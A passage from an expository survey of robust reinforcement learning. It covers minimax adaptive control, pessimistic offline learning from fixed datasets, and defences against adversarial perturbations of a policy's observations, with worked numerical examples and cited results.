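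*Minimax dual control with finite-dimensional information state* (2023) defines an information state as a summary that the controller can compute, update from each new observation, and use to act optimally. The totals serve as the information state here, as beliefs do when the moves are random, but they require no probabilities. *Output Feedback Minimax Adaptive Control* (Kjellqvist and Rantzer, 2024) describes storing the totals either as one number per pair or, for a long list, as a single matrix of accumulated products from which any total can be recovered. With three state variables and one input, that matrix is seven by seven, regardless of the number of steps.

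Even with a small summary, the exact dynamic program is intractable in most cases, according to *An Online Learning Analysis of Minimax Adaptive Control* (2023). Rantzer therefore fixes a simple form for the controller and proves a bound on its cost. For each pair i, the designer computes the feedback Kᵢ that would be best if that pair were known to be true. At every step, the controller finds the pair k with the smallest total and applies u = −K_k x. The bound holds if certain matrix inequalities have a solution. The designer searches for one with a convex program, and raises λ and tries again if the program finds none.

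Acting on the wrong pair is tolerable because it produces evidence. If two pairs predict next states a distance D apart, the actual state cannot be close to both, and the average of the two totals rises by at least D²/4. A mistake large enough to matter therefore produces evidence against at least one of the pairs.

Rantzer's example is a double integrator whose input has an unknown sign, like a frictionless cart whose motor may be wired backwards. No linear feedback stabilises the cart under both wirings. The adaptive controller measures only the position y and applies

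uₜ = ∓(1.786 yₜ − 1.288 yₜ₋₁ + 1.288 uₜ₋₁).

The policy picks the sign from one running sum, which records whether past inputs pushed the cart in the expected direction. When λ = 19² and the cart starts at y = 1, with the previous position and input both zero, the cost is at most 155. If the sign were known, the bound would be 20.6.

With this λ, the errors are at most 19 times as large as the disturbances when the system starts from rest. By the small-gain theorem, the loop then stays stable even if the model omits some dynamics, as long as their gain is below 1/19, which is a small margin. In a simulation, Rantzer reversed the sign at step 10, although the method assumes it is fixed. The controller recovered, but more slowly than it had learned the first time, because the earlier data still supported the old sign.

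How much of the 19 is unavoidable? For a narrower class of systems, Rantzer (2025), in *On Minimax Optimal Dual Control for Fully Actuated Systems*, gives an exact answer. Every state variable has its own input, B is the identity matrix or its negative, A is α times an unknown orthogonal matrix, and inputs cost nothing. If A and B were known, the controller could cancel Ax completely and the errors would be no larger than the disturbances. When they are unknown, the smallest possible ratio is

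α + √(1 + α²),

which is 2.41 for α = 1. Rantzer says that two inequalities in the proof still need elaboration. They affect only the claim that a controller achieves this ratio. With a single state variable, Glenn Vinnicombe had already proved that claim in 2004, and Rantzer's lower bound confirms his conjecture that nothing smaller is possible.

The optimal controller in this class behaves much like the learning policy in the three-state example. With one state variable and no data, it can toss a coin to choose between the inputs αx and −αx. One input cancels the state and the other doubles its effect, so the result shows which sign to keep. As evidence accumulates, the average input moves towards the one that would cancel the state. The controller stops randomising once the evidence is strong enough relative to the size of the state.

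*Minimax optimal dual control* (Rantzer, 2026) extends the approach to systems with one input whose effect can be any vector in a bounded set, so the list of models is no longer finite. The method still requires A to be known. In a two-variable example that is unstable without control, the guaranteed ratio is 10. In the simulation, the controller did nothing for three steps because the state was in a region where exploring was not yet worthwhile. It then randomised its input once and quickly learned the unknown vector.

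When sensors measure only part of the state, Kjellqvist and Rantzer run one observer per model. Each observer estimates the state on the assumption that its model is true, and the observers' states and past errors form the information state. They design a controller for two unstable systems that react to a brief push almost identically at first and then drift in opposite directions. A controller that switches at every step could respond to the wrong part of this reaction. Switching too fast can also destabilise a system that would be stable under each feedback alone. Their controllers can therefore keep the same feedback for several steps.

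### Short memory

Grand-Clément objects that history-dependent policies may have to track everything that has happened, which makes them hard to store and deploy. They are also hard to verify, since an engineer has to consider every way of reaching a state to know what the policy will do there.

A policy can instead have a small memory with fixed rules for updating it. In the example with p equal to ¼ or ¾, the simplest rule repeats an action that led to G and switches after one that led to B. A slightly larger memory keeps the counter n but limits it to the range −2 to 2. At γ = 0.9 the guarantees are as follows.

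| What the policy remembers | Guarantee |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.37 |
| The last action and its result | 2.85 |
| The counter, limited to −2 to 2 | 3.02 |
| The counter without limits | 3.04 |

Five memory values thus capture 97 per cent of what unlimited memory adds. They also make the policy easy to check. Under any one model, the state and the memory together form a Markov chain, here with at most 15 combinations, so solving one system of 15 linear equations gives the exact return. The worst case over a list of models is the lowest of these returns, which takes one such system per model to find.

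The engineer does not have to invent the memory rules. If updating the memory counts as part of the action, a policy with short memory is a stationary policy on the enlarged state, and the gradient method from the second repair can improve it. The method can still stop at a local optimum, and a short memory is not always enough. If each of ten simulators requires a different action in the same state, the policy needs at least ten memory values to act correctly in all of them.

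A short memory lets the policy adapt faster when the model changes, an advantage that the fixed-model guarantee does not cover. Suppose p is ¾ for the first 20 visits to S and then changes to ¼. At the change, the unlimited counter is at about 10, and it needs about 20 more visits to return to zero. Until it does, the policy keeps choosing what is now the worse action. The limited counter gets from 2 to zero in about three visits.

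## Conservative policies learned from a fixed dataset

The policies in the previous section learn by trying actions, which is often too risky or unethical. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, give the examples of clinical trials and online education, where the environment includes people and no accurate simulator exists. Offline reinforcement learning learns from a fixed dataset instead, but the policy that produced the data will have tried some actions rarely or never, so their estimated values are guesses.

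Pessimism replaces such guesses with low estimates. One method lowers the value estimate for each state-action pair separately, which keeps greedy improvement valid. The other lowers the value estimate for a whole policy at its starting state, which is less cautious but brings back the problem of linked states.

### Why the highest estimate misleads

Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, use a single decision to explain the danger of choosing the action with the highest estimated value. Suppose one action is worth 1 and the dataset contains 100 trials of it, while 100 other actions are worth 0 and have one trial each. Each trial has random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the 100 single results averages about 2.5, so the action with the highest estimate is almost always a worthless one. Each estimate is right on average, but choosing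 the highest favours actions with lucky errors, a problem Jin and colleagues call spurious correlation.

Suppose we now subtract a penalty of 3.5/√N from each estimate, where N is the number of trials. This penalty is large enough to cover the errors of all 101 actions at once with about 95 per cent probability. The good action's estimate falls by 0.35, and the others fall by 3.5 each. A worthless action now scores highest in fewer than one dataset in 500.

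Overestimates thus do more harm than underestimates. Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020) prove a general bound with this asymmetry in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*. Choosing the policy with the highest estimated value loses little if at least one good policy is not badly underestimated and no policy is badly overestimated. Without pessimism, the second condition requires data about every policy. A process that branches two ways at each of 20 steps has about a million paths, so a dataset will typically leave some almost unvisited.

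### A penalty for each state and action

Jin and colleagues extend the penalty to processes with H steps, each with a reward between 0 and 1. Their algorithm, pessimistic value iteration, works backwards from the last step and computes

Q̂(s, a) = estimated reward + estimated value of the next state − Γ(s, a).

The penalty Γ(s, a) must, with high probability, be at least as large as the error in the two estimates for all states, actions and steps at once. The algorithm then takes the action with the highest Q̂ in each state. This greedy step is valid because the penalty in one state doesn't depend on what the policy does in another.

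The guarantee follows in two steps. First, each penalty covers the error in its estimate, so the final policy earns at least its computed value. Second, compare it with the optimal policy π*. If we evaluate π* by the same penalised calculation, each step lowers its value by at most 2Γ, once for the error and once for the penalty. The greedy policy's computed value is at least as high as that of π*, so

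shortfall of the learned policy ≤ 2 × (sum of Γ over the H steps, averaged over the runs of π*).

Only the states and actions that π* visits appear in this bound. In the example with 101 actions, the shortfall is at most 0.7. Adding more untested actions would raise that limit only slightly, because the penalty would have to be slightly wider to cover them all.

The size of the penalty still matters. The simplest version subtracts an amount proportional to H/√N, as if the value of the next state could always vary over its full range. Yin and Wang (2021), in *Towards Instance-Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism*, replace this with

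√(variance / N) + H/N,

where the variance is that of the reward plus the next state's value, as estimated from the data. With H = 20 and 400 trials, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the simple penalty is 1. If the next state's value has a standard deviation of 2, the new penalty is 0.15, and if the outcome is certain it is 0.05. Yin and Wang also prove a lower bound for individual problems that nearly matches what their method achieves, provided that the logged policy sometimes takes every action that π* takes.

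That result concerns problems with a separate estimate for every state and action. When states share unknowns, penalties have the same weakness as the rectangular extension, because they are set as if the worst error could occur everywhere at once.

### Scoring the whole policy at the start

Suppose a process starts in state L or R with equal probability and ends after one decision. The log contains 200 visits to each state, and the logged policy always took the standard action, which earned 0.4. Background knowledge implies that a new action, which the policy never tried, earns 1 in one state and 0 in the other, so there are two candidate value functions.

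| | Standard, L | New, L | Standard, R | New, R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f₁ | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 0 |
| f₂ | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 1 |

Both fit the data perfectly. The set of candidates that fit the data is called the version space.

A method that takes the lowest value of each action separately gives the new action a value of 0 in both states, so it chooses the standard action, which guarantees 0.4. But a policy that always takes the new action earns ½(1 + 0) = 0.5 under either function. A method that scores the whole policy finds this option because it uses the same function for both states. Always taking the new action hedges between the two functions, as the coin toss does in the shared-parameter example.

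Greedy improvement fails here, however, because it cycles between two policies that both guarantee less than the logged one. If the first policy takes the new action only in L, its value is lowest under f₂, at 0.2. Greedy improvement against f₂ produces a policy that takes the new action only in R. That policy earns 0.2 under f₁, and greedy improvement against f₁ leads back to the first policy.

In longer processes, the states are also linked because whether a value function fits the data depends on what the policy will do in the next state. Changing the policy in one state can therefore change which functions are in the version space, as well as which of them is lowest.

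### Bellman-consistent pessimism

Tengyang Xie and co-authors turn this idea into a general method in *Bellman-consistent Pessimism for Offline Reinforcement Learning*. They start with a class F of candidate functions f(s, a), each of which could be the value of taking a in s and following the policy π afterwards. The true value function satisfies a Bellman equation, so the method tests how well each f satisfies it on the n logged transitions. Write f(s′, π) for the average of f(s′, a) over the actions of π. The squared error of a prediction g is

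L(g, f) = (1/n) Σ [ g(s, a) − r − γ f(s′, π) ]²,

and the test statistic is

E(f, π) = L(f, f) − min over g in F of L(g, f).

The subtraction removes the part of the error that comes from chance. Suppose an action earns nothing and leads to a state worth 1 or 0 with equal probability. If we ignore discounting, the action is worth ½, but this correct value has a squared error of ¼ on every transition. No other prediction has a lower average squared error, so the difference is 0. Without the subtraction, a function that wrongly valued both next states at ½ would look better than the true one, because its error would be zero.

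The version space of π contains every f with E(f, π) ≤ ε. The method scores π by the lowest f(s₀, π) in this set, where s₀ is the starting state, and returns the policy with the highest score.

If ε is large enough that the true value function always passes the test, no policy's score exceeds its true return. The returned policy π̂ also scores at least as high as any other policy π. So

return of π − return of π̂ ≤ return of π − score of π.

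An unreliable estimate for some other policy therefore does no harm, as long as one good policy has a score close to its true return. Xie and co-authors bound the difference, up to a constant, by

V/(1 − γ) · √( C log(|F||Π|/δ) / n ).

V is the largest possible value, |F| and |Π| are the numbers of candidate functions and policies, and δ is the probability that the bound fails. C measures coverage. It is the largest factor by which a candidate's squared Bellman error can be greater on the states and actions that π visits than on the logged ones. Jiang and Xie point out that C is generally unknown, which is a problem for the naive approach of subtracting an error bound containing C from each policy's estimated return. The version space makes this adjustment automatically, because it can contain candidates that give a poorly covered policy lower values.

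In the proof, ε is 139V² log(|F||Π|/δ)/n when the class fits perfectly. If rewards are between 0 and 1, γ = 0.9, δ = 0.05, and there are a million candidate functions and a million policies, ε is still 0.43 with a million transitions. A function with a typical one-step error of about 0.65 therefore passes. A user would want a much smaller ε, but the proof would not cover it.

The class F must also satisfy Bellman completeness, which means that for any f in F, the exact one-step prediction from f is also in F. Jiang and Xie stress that adding functions to F can break this condition, because the prediction from each new function must also be in F. In ordinary regression, by contrast, a richer class always fits at least as well.

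### The gain in the linear case

A common way to handle many states is to describe each state and action by a list of d numbers, φ(s, a), and to assume that values are linear in these features. The penalty of Jin and colleagues is then

Γ(s, a) = β √( φ(s, a)ᵀ Λ⁻¹ φ(s, a) ).

The matrix Λ is the sum of φφᵀ over the logged data, plus the identity matrix, so the penalty is large in directions with little data. The factor β grows in proportion to d. Translated to the discounted setting, the resulting error bound is proportional to √(d²/n), while the version-space bound is proportional to √(d/n). With d = 100 features, the version-space guarantee needs about one-hundredth as much data for the same accuracy.

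Xie and co-authors claim this improvement for a small, finite set of actions. An earlier version of their proof used greedy policies and contained a mistake. Correcting it would have made the bound depend on the number of actions, so they switched to softmax policies, which give every action a positive probability that rises smoothly with its score. Part of the gap may also come from the proof for the penalty method, since Jin and colleagues note that splitting the sample can reduce the factor d in β.

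The two methods still differ in the data coverage they need. Suppose a policy encounters the features (1, 1) and (1, −1) equally often, and the log contains only (1, 0). The two values are θ₁ + θ₂ and θ₁ − θ₂, and the data determine θ₁ but not θ₂. The penalty method subtracts a penalty for the uncertainty about θ₂ in both cases. But the policy's average value is θ₁, so it is nearly the same under every function in the version space. In general, according to Jiang and Xie, the version-space method needs data only on a policy's average features, whereas the penalty method needs data in every direction the policy visits.

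### A soft step instead of a greedy one

Comparing every policy in this way takes far too much computation, so Xie and co-authors also give a practical algorithm, pessimistic soft policy iteration:

1. Start with a policy π₁ that chooses all actions with equal probability.
2. In round t, find the function fₜ in F that minimises f(s₀, πₜ) + λE(f, πₜ). This function is called the critic.
3. Multiply the probability of each action in each state by exp(η fₜ(s, a)), and rescale the probabilities so that they sum to one.
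4. After T rounds, draw one of the policies π₁ to π_T at random and follow it for the whole run.

Step 2 replaces the limit on E with a penalty weighted by λ. Ideally, πₜ would be greedy for its own critic, but Jiang and Xie point out that this is impossible because the critic is computed from πₜ. The soft step instead uses the sum of all the critics so far, which makes it one of the no-regret rules described under the third repair.

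In the example with L and R, the algorithm runs as follows when η = 1. It uses f₁ when both functions are equally low.

| Round | Probability of new action, L | Probability of new action, R | Critic | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | f₁ | 0.450 |
| 2 | 0.65 | 0.40 | f₂ | 0.391 |
| 3 | 0.55 | 0.55 | f₁ | 0.455 |
| 21 | 0.88 | 0.88 | f₁ | 0.488 |
| 41 | 0.98 | 0.98 | f₁ | 0.498 |

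The critics alternate, as they did with greedy improvement. But in each state, one critic scores the new action 0.6 higher than the standard one and the other scores it only 0.4 lower, so every pair of rounds moves the policy towards the new action in both states. A random draw from the first 40 policies guarantees 0.467.

The policy again improves in each state separately, even though the states are linked. This works because the links affect only the critic. For each round, the proof constructs a decision process with the true transition probabilities and rewards chosen so that fₜ is the value function of πₜ. Since the transition probabilities are the same in every round, how often the comparison policy visits a given state doesn't change between rounds. If the regret is small in each state, its average over those visits is therefore small too.

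The practical algorithm has a weaker guarantee than the exact method. With a general class of functions, its error shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/5), where n is the size of the dataset, compared with n^(−1/2) for the exact method. Reducing the error tenfold therefore takes 100,000 times as much data instead of 100 times. In the linear case, the rate is n^(−1/3), so it takes 1,000 times as much. More rounds reduce the regret but also allow more complicated policies, which are more likely to exploit errors in the data. For general classes, the best number of rounds, T, grows in proportion to n^(2/5).

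### Not falling below the logged policy

An organisation that replaces a working policy will want the new one to be no worse. The data always cover the policy that produced them (C = 1), so a policy learned with the exact method of Xie and co-authors can be worse than that policy only by the statistical error. This error can still be large when there are few data.

*Adversarially Trained Actor Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) changes the objective to protect against this. The policy, or actor, moves first, and the critic responds. Instead of the policy's value at the start, they compete over its advantage on the logged data,

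A(π, f) = average over the log of [ f(s, π) − f(s, a) ],

where a is the action the logged policy took. The critic minimises A(π, f) + βE(π, f), and the actor maximises A(π, f) while anticipating the critic's choice. Here E is again the Bellman error, and β is a weight that the designer chooses.

The logged policy has an average advantage of 0 over itself, whatever f is. The actor could have chosen that policy, so the final policy π̂ and its critic f̂ satisfy A(π̂, f̂) ≥ 0. Let Q be the true value function of π̂, which has no Bellman error. If Q is among the candidates,

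A(π̂, Q) = A(π̂, Q) + βE(π̂, Q) ≥ A(π̂, f̂) + βE(π̂, f̂) ≥ A(π̂, f̂) ≥ 0.

The first inequality holds because f̂ is the critic's best response. By a standard identity, the return of π̂ exceeds that of the logged policy by A(π̂, Q)/(1 − γ), so π̂ is at least as good. This holds for every β ≥ 0 if there is enough data for the averages to be accurate. A badly chosen β may limit the improvement, but it should not make π̂ worse than the logged policy.

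Relative pessimism can also choose a different policy from the one with the highest worst-case return. Suppose the data leave two possibilities for a single decision. The logged action is worth 0.2 or 0.8, a second action is worth 0.1 more in either case, and a third is worth 0.35 for certain. The third action has the highest worst-case return, but it may be 0.45 worse than the logged action. Relative pessimism chooses the second action because it is better than the logged one in both cases.

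*Optimization Solution Functions as Deterministic Policies for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses the same objective for policies that choose each action by solving an optimisation problem. These policies are insensitive to errors in the value function only when their parameters are close to the best ones, and relative pessimism is meant to protect them when the parameters are further away.

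### Keeping models instead of value functions

Masatoshi Uehara and Wen Sun developed a version of this approach in 2021 that keeps a set of transition models, so the problem is again the original robust one. Jiang and Xie describe the general form, which scores each model by its log-loss, the average of −log P(s′ | s, a) over the logged transitions. The uncertainty set is the version space, which contains every model whose log-loss is close to the lowest.

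In the three-state example, action 1 reached G in 15 of 20 trials. A standard 95 per cent cutoff keeps every p whose total log-loss is within 1.92 of the minimum, which gives a range from about 0.54 to 0.90, compared with 0.45 to 1 from Hoeffding's inequality. With γ = ½, the narrower range raises the guaranteed value of always taking action 1 from 0.30 to 0.36.

If a few parameters determine the transitions in many states, the version space preserves the dependence between those states. The guarantee also doesn't weaken as the number of policies grows, because the test of a model doesn't depend on the policy. But a version space with shared parameters is usually not rectangular, and finding the worst model in it can be NP-hard.

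Li, Kuhn and Sutter (2025), in *Towards Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning*, accept this difficulty in exchange for the tightest possible bound. They maximise the long-run average reward and assume only a single logged run, from a policy that may be unknown. Their uncertainty set contains every model for which

Σₛ,ₐ (share of the log spent in s with action a) × KL( observed next states ‖ model's next states ) ≤ ρ,

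where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This is again one budget for the whole process, and states with more data use it up faster. The probability that the estimated return of a policy exceeds its true return shrinks roughly like exp(−ρT), where T is the length of the log. With 1,000 steps, ρ = 0.003 gives about 5 per cent. Li and colleagues prove that, for long logs, no other estimate that is equally reliable in this sense is less conservative.

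They adapt the actor-critic scheme from the second repair and again claim to reach a nearly optimal policy after about 1/ε⁴ rounds. The earlier doubts about tied worst models therefore apply here too. In their experiments on standard test problems, the method was competitive with leading alternatives.

### From the proofs to neural networks

The experimental evidence is much thinner than the theory. Xie and co-authors report no experiments and leave benchmark tests to future work. Buckman and colleagues report results that agree with their analysis, but they tested penalties on small problems: a grid world and, with neural networks, four simplified Atari games.

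In their 2025 review, Jiang and Xie describe gaps between theory and practice for both kinds of pessimism. The penalty method needs a reliable error estimate for every state and action, which is hard to get from a neural network. A common shortcut is to treat the network's last layer as fixed features and apply the linear formula, but the proof does not cover this. The version-space method has to minimise over functions while estimating their Bellman error, which is itself a minimax problem and difficult to tune.

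The adversarially trained actor-critic avoids part of this difficulty by using dynamic-programming-style updates for its critic, but it loses the guarantee as a result. When a process has a fixed number of steps, dynamic programming fits the values of the last step first and then leaves them unchanged. Pessimism about the starting state can therefore hardly influence the values of later steps, although it was meant to select one consistent function for the whole process.

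Another open problem arises when the policy is a separate network, as is usual for continuous actions such as motor torques. The soft step assumes that the algorithm can adjust the policy in each state independently. With a network, reducing the error in some states can increase it in others. How much each state's error should count depends on how often the comparison policy visits that state, which is unknown.

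Many practitioners use a simpler method, an ordinary algorithm with a penalty for departing from the logged policy. Buckman and colleagues show that this penalty is a crude special case of an uncertainty penalty, because it ignores the amount of data. The method may not find the optimal policy even with unlimited data. In their formulation, any penalty weight of at least 1 − γ results in pure imitation, so a weight of 0.01 is enough when γ = 0.99.

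A penalty on the action probabilities can also be too strict or too lenient, depending on its form. Suppose there is only one state, and the logged policy tosses a coin between two actions, so the data cover both well. Over 20 steps, a policy that always takes the first action is about a million times as likely as the logged policy to produce that sequence of actions. A limit on this ratio would rule the policy out, even though the data cover the action it takes. The usual penalty is the logarithm of the ratio, which Jiang and Xie consider too weak by itself to keep a policy within the data, as in the earlier example of the strange answer.

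### How much pessimism?

Pessimism can reject a good policy simply because nobody has tried it. To let the user adjust this, Buckman and colleagues multiply the penalty by a number α between 0 and 1. For a comparison policy with uncertainty u, in a problem where the most uncertain policy has uncertainty U, their bound on the shortfall is

(shortfall of the comparison policy) + (1 + α)u + (1 − α)U.

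They say that the best α generally lies between the extremes, but their bound does not support this. Since U is at least as large as u, raising α never increases the bound. If the comparison policy is optimal, with u = 0.1 and U = 2, the bound falls from 2.1 at α = 0 to 0.2 at α = 1. A smaller α may still do better on typical problems, where the largest possible errors don't all occur, but experiments would have to show that.

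A more basic objection is that, as Jiang and Xie observe, maximising the worst-case return is no longer the same as minimising the worst-case regret. Regret is the shortfall from the best policy for the true model. Suppose one action is worth between 0.4 and 0.5 and another between 0.3 and 1. A pessimistic learner chooses the first because its worst case is better, but that action could turn out 0.6 worse than the second, while the second can be at most 0.2 worse than the first. Taking the first action a quarter of the time limits the expected regret to 0.15.

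With only two actions, the one whose interval has the higher midpoint always has the lower worst-case regret. If the estimates are at the midpoints, a method without pessimism would choose the same action, so not every kind of worst-case protection requires pessimism. Pessimism is appropriate if the policy must reach a certain return, but regret is a better measure if missing a large improvement would be as bad as an equal loss.

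The argument for ignoring uncertainty does not hold when many actions are poorly tested. In the earlier example with 101 actions, the well-tested action is worth at least 0.65, and the poorly tested action with the best result is worth between about −1 and 6. Choosing the well-tested action risks a regret of about 5.4. Choosing the other risks a regret of 6.6, because it could be worth about −1 while another poorly tested action is worth about 5.6. The regret criterion therefore selects the well-tested action, as pessimism does.

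Jin and colleagues also prove that some of the loss is unavoidable. For linear problems, no method can improve on theirs in the worst case by more than factors that depend on the number of features and steps. The unavoidable loss comes from uncertainty about the states and actions that the optimal policy visits, and only more data about them can reduce it.

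## Attackers who alter what the policy observes

An attacker who tampers with a car's GPS signal changes what the policy observes, but not the transition probabilities or the rewards. The car's actual location and its response to the controls are unaffected, but the policy chooses an action for the wrong location.

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (2020) describes this situation as a state-adversarial Markov decision process. The transition model P is known. The attacker sees the true state s and sends the policy an observation o from a permitted set B(s), for example all readings within a distance ε (the attacker's budget) of the true one. The policy sees only o and acts according to π(a | o), while the reward and the next state depend on s.

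For a fixed stationary policy, the attacker faces an ordinary decision process, as the adversary did with rectangular sets. Its actions are the observations it can send, and the worst-case values satisfy

v(s) = min over o in B(s) of Σₐ π(a | o) Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) [ r(s, a, s′) + γ v(s′) ].

Again, a single attack is worst from every starting state, and value iteration finds it. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) computes this attack for a small grid world with a target and several traps. The optimal policy reaches the target if nobody interferes, but an attacker who can shift the reported position by one cell makes it run into a trap repeatedly. The policy was an exact table, so the weakness did not come from errors in how a neural network processes its input.

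### One action for several states

Improving the policy is harder, because several true states can produce the same observation, and the policy's response to it has to work for all of them. This links the policy's choices across states, while the attacker can choose freely in each one. The reverse was true with a shared unknown, which linked the adversary's choices and left the policy's free.

The 2020 paper shows the consequences in an example with three states, S₁, S₂ and S₃, and two actions, staying and moving on. Moving on leads from S₁ to S₂, from S₂ to S₃ and from S₃ back to S₁. The policy earns 1 for moving on in S₁ or for staying in S₂ or S₃, and nothing otherwise. The attacker may report any state as any other, and the discount factor γ is 0.99.

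Without an attacker, the best policy moves on in S₁ and stays in the other two states, which earns 100 from every starting state. An attacker can reduce this to 0 by reporting S₁ as S₂ and the other two states as S₁, so that the policy always takes the wrong action. The table compares this worst case with the guarantees of other policies.

| Policy | From S₁ | From S₂ | From S₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
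| Best policy without an attacker | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always move on | 33.7 | 33.0 | 33.3 |
| Toss a fair coin | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Stay with probability 0.9 | 60.7 | 65.9 | 63.4 |
| Always stay | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Move on once, then always stay | 100 | 99 | 0 |

A stationary policy can't raise its guarantee here by responding differently to different reports, because the attacker can send the same report at every step. The policy then does no better than one that always responds the way it does to that report. To guarantee 100 from S₂ and S₃, a stationary policy must always stay, but then it earns nothing from S₁, so no stationary policy is best from every state.

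Here, the first step of greedy improvement can make the policy worse. Suppose the current policy always stays, with worst-case values of 0, 100 and 100 in the three states. In S₁, moving on once would be worth 1 + 0.99 · 100 = 100, so the greedy step changes the action there and keeps the actions in the other states. The new policy is the first one in the table, which guarantees only 0 from every state.

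The last policy in the table uses memory and earns 100 from S₁ whatever the attacker reports. The 2020 paper left open whether a policy with memory could be best from every start. Kaplowitz, Bohnet Zurcher and colleagues (2026) use the same example in *Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs* to prove that such a policy need not exist. A policy must move on at the first step to earn 100 from S₁ but must stay to earn 100 from S₂, and the attacker can send the same first report in both cases.

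If the starting distribution is given, an optimal policy with memory exists, and it forms an equilibrium with some attack. Kaplowitz and colleagues compute approximate equilibria by splitting each step in two, so that the attacker acts in one half and the policy in the other. This lets them use an existing solver for games in which only one player sees the state. In one of their largest tests, they look 12 steps ahead in the Atari game Freeway.

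The conflict disappears if the attacker can only confuse states that have the same best action. *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error* (2024) proves that, under a continuity condition, this holds for almost every state with a unique best action when the budget is small enough. For a fixed budget ε, the exceptions essentially lie within ε of a boundary where the best action changes. *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* (2025) extends the resulting training method to policy-gradient algorithms. But a process may spend much of its time near such boundaries, and an attacker has an incentive to steer it there.

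Greedy improvement also works if the attacker actually moves the process to a nearby state and the policy observes the new state, because the policy can then choose each state's action separately. *Learning Robust Policy against Disturbance in Transition Dynamics via State-Conservative Policy Optimization* (Kuang, Lu and colleagues, 2021) uses this model for errors in the dynamics. In the three-state example, such an attacker could do no harm, because every state has an action that earns 1.

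### Penalising differences in action

If nearby observations lead to nearly the same action, the attacker has little influence. The 2020 paper therefore subtracts a penalty during training, equal to a weight times the average over visited states of

max over o in B(s) of D( π(· | s), π(· | o) ),

where D measures the difference between two distributions over actions. The program finds the maximum by a noisy gradient search, or bounds it by convex relaxation, which computes limits on the network's output over the whole of B(s).

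The justification is a bound on how much an attack can cost:

ordinary return − worst-case return ≤ α × average difference in action, with α = 2 r_max / (1 − γ)².

The difference is total variation, the largest change in the probability of any set of actions, and r_max is the largest absolute reward. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026) gives the bound in this form, correcting the constant in the original. For γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, α is 20,000, but no attack can lower the return by more than 100, so the bound is informative only if the average difference is below 0.005. The bound explains the direction of the penalty but hardly ever gives a useful guarantee.

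The measured effect was large. For Atari games, the 2020 paper used deep Q-networks, which estimate the value of each action from the screen image. The attack followed the network's gradient for ten steps and could change each pixel by at most 1/255 of the brightness range. The penalised networks in this table used convex relaxation, and the last column gives the share of actions proven to stay the same under any attack within the 1/255 limit.

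| Game | Ordinary, no attack | Ordinary, attacked | Penalised, no attack | Penalised, attacked | Certified actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | −21 | 21 | 21 | 100% |
| Freeway | 34 | 0 | 30 | 30 | 100% |
| BankHeist | 1,308 | 56 | 1,235 | 1,232 | 98.4% |
| RoadRunner | 45,534 | 0 | 44,638 | 44,732 | 47.5% |

The experiments also included simulated robots. For the four-legged Ant, the strongest of five attacks reduced an ordinary policy's reward from 1,487 to 142, but reduced a penalised policy's reward only from 2,186 to 2,007. Training on attacked observations at every step did not help, and the resulting policy earned −52 under attack. Results on other robots were less stable. A penalised policy for the two-legged Walker2d averaged 1,986 under attack, with a standard deviation of 1,993 across episodes.

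The penalty treats all changes of action alike, whether they send the agent into a wall or just around the other side of an obstacle. The policy still chooses its route by the ordinary return, so it may pass through places where one wrong action is disastrous.

### Training against a learned attacker

Finding the attacker's best response is an ordinary decision problem, so reinforcement learning can be used to search for it. Zhang and colleagues train a second network that takes the true state as input, outputs a change to the observation, and is trained to maximise the negative of the policy's reward. This attacker doesn't need the policy's gradients. On the simulated robots Ant and HalfCheetah, the strongest earlier attack had cut the reward to less than a tenth of normal. The learned attacker made the robots run in the opposite direction, which gave a large negative reward. It also lowered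 the rewards of policies trained with the penalty.

The ATLA defence alternates between training this attacker and training the policy. If each side trained until it reached its best response, the two would cycle, as they did with the shared parameter. In the three-state example, suppose the attacker reports S₁ as S₂ and the other two states as S₁. The policy can earn 100 by learning to move on when it sees S₂ and stay when it sees S₁. The attacker can then reduce the return to 0 by reporting S₁ and S₂ truthfully and S₃ as S₂. The best response to that attack is the original policy, so the cycle starts again. Smaller training steps dampen these swings but are not guaranteed to end them.

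Against a fixed attacker, the policy faces a partially observable problem, in which earlier observations help identify the true state. Zhang and colleagues therefore also gave the policy a recurrent network as memory, and found that this could make it more robust. They report the best results at the time under strong attacks, though in some environments they had to combine alternating training with the penalty to achieve this. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) adapts alternating training to algorithms that reuse stored experience, which addresses one of its main drawbacks.

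*Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that perturbations compound over a run, so a training attacker that is too strong can again leave the policy nothing to learn from, while one that is too weak produces no real robustness. Random disturbances can be far too weak. In *Admissable* (2026), the attacker hides one feature of the observation. Policies trained with randomly hidden features did worse on all three test robots than policies trained against an adversary. On Ant, the policies trained with random hiding failed catastrophically when the most important feature was missing.

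### Estimating worst-case values

WocaR-RL (Liang et al., 2022) avoids training an attacker. It learns a second value function, Q_wc(s, a), which estimates the value of taking action a in state s and being attacked from then on. The update uses the lowest value among the actions that an attack could induce in the next state. The method identifies those actions from bounds on the network's output, so it can learn from unattacked runs. The policy then favours actions with high worst-case values as well as high ordinary values.

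Suppose a short route earns 10, or −50 if an attack succeeds, while a longer one earns 8, or 6 if an attack succeeds. A large enough weight on worst-case values makes the policy take the longer route, even if an attacker can disturb its actions equally easily on both.

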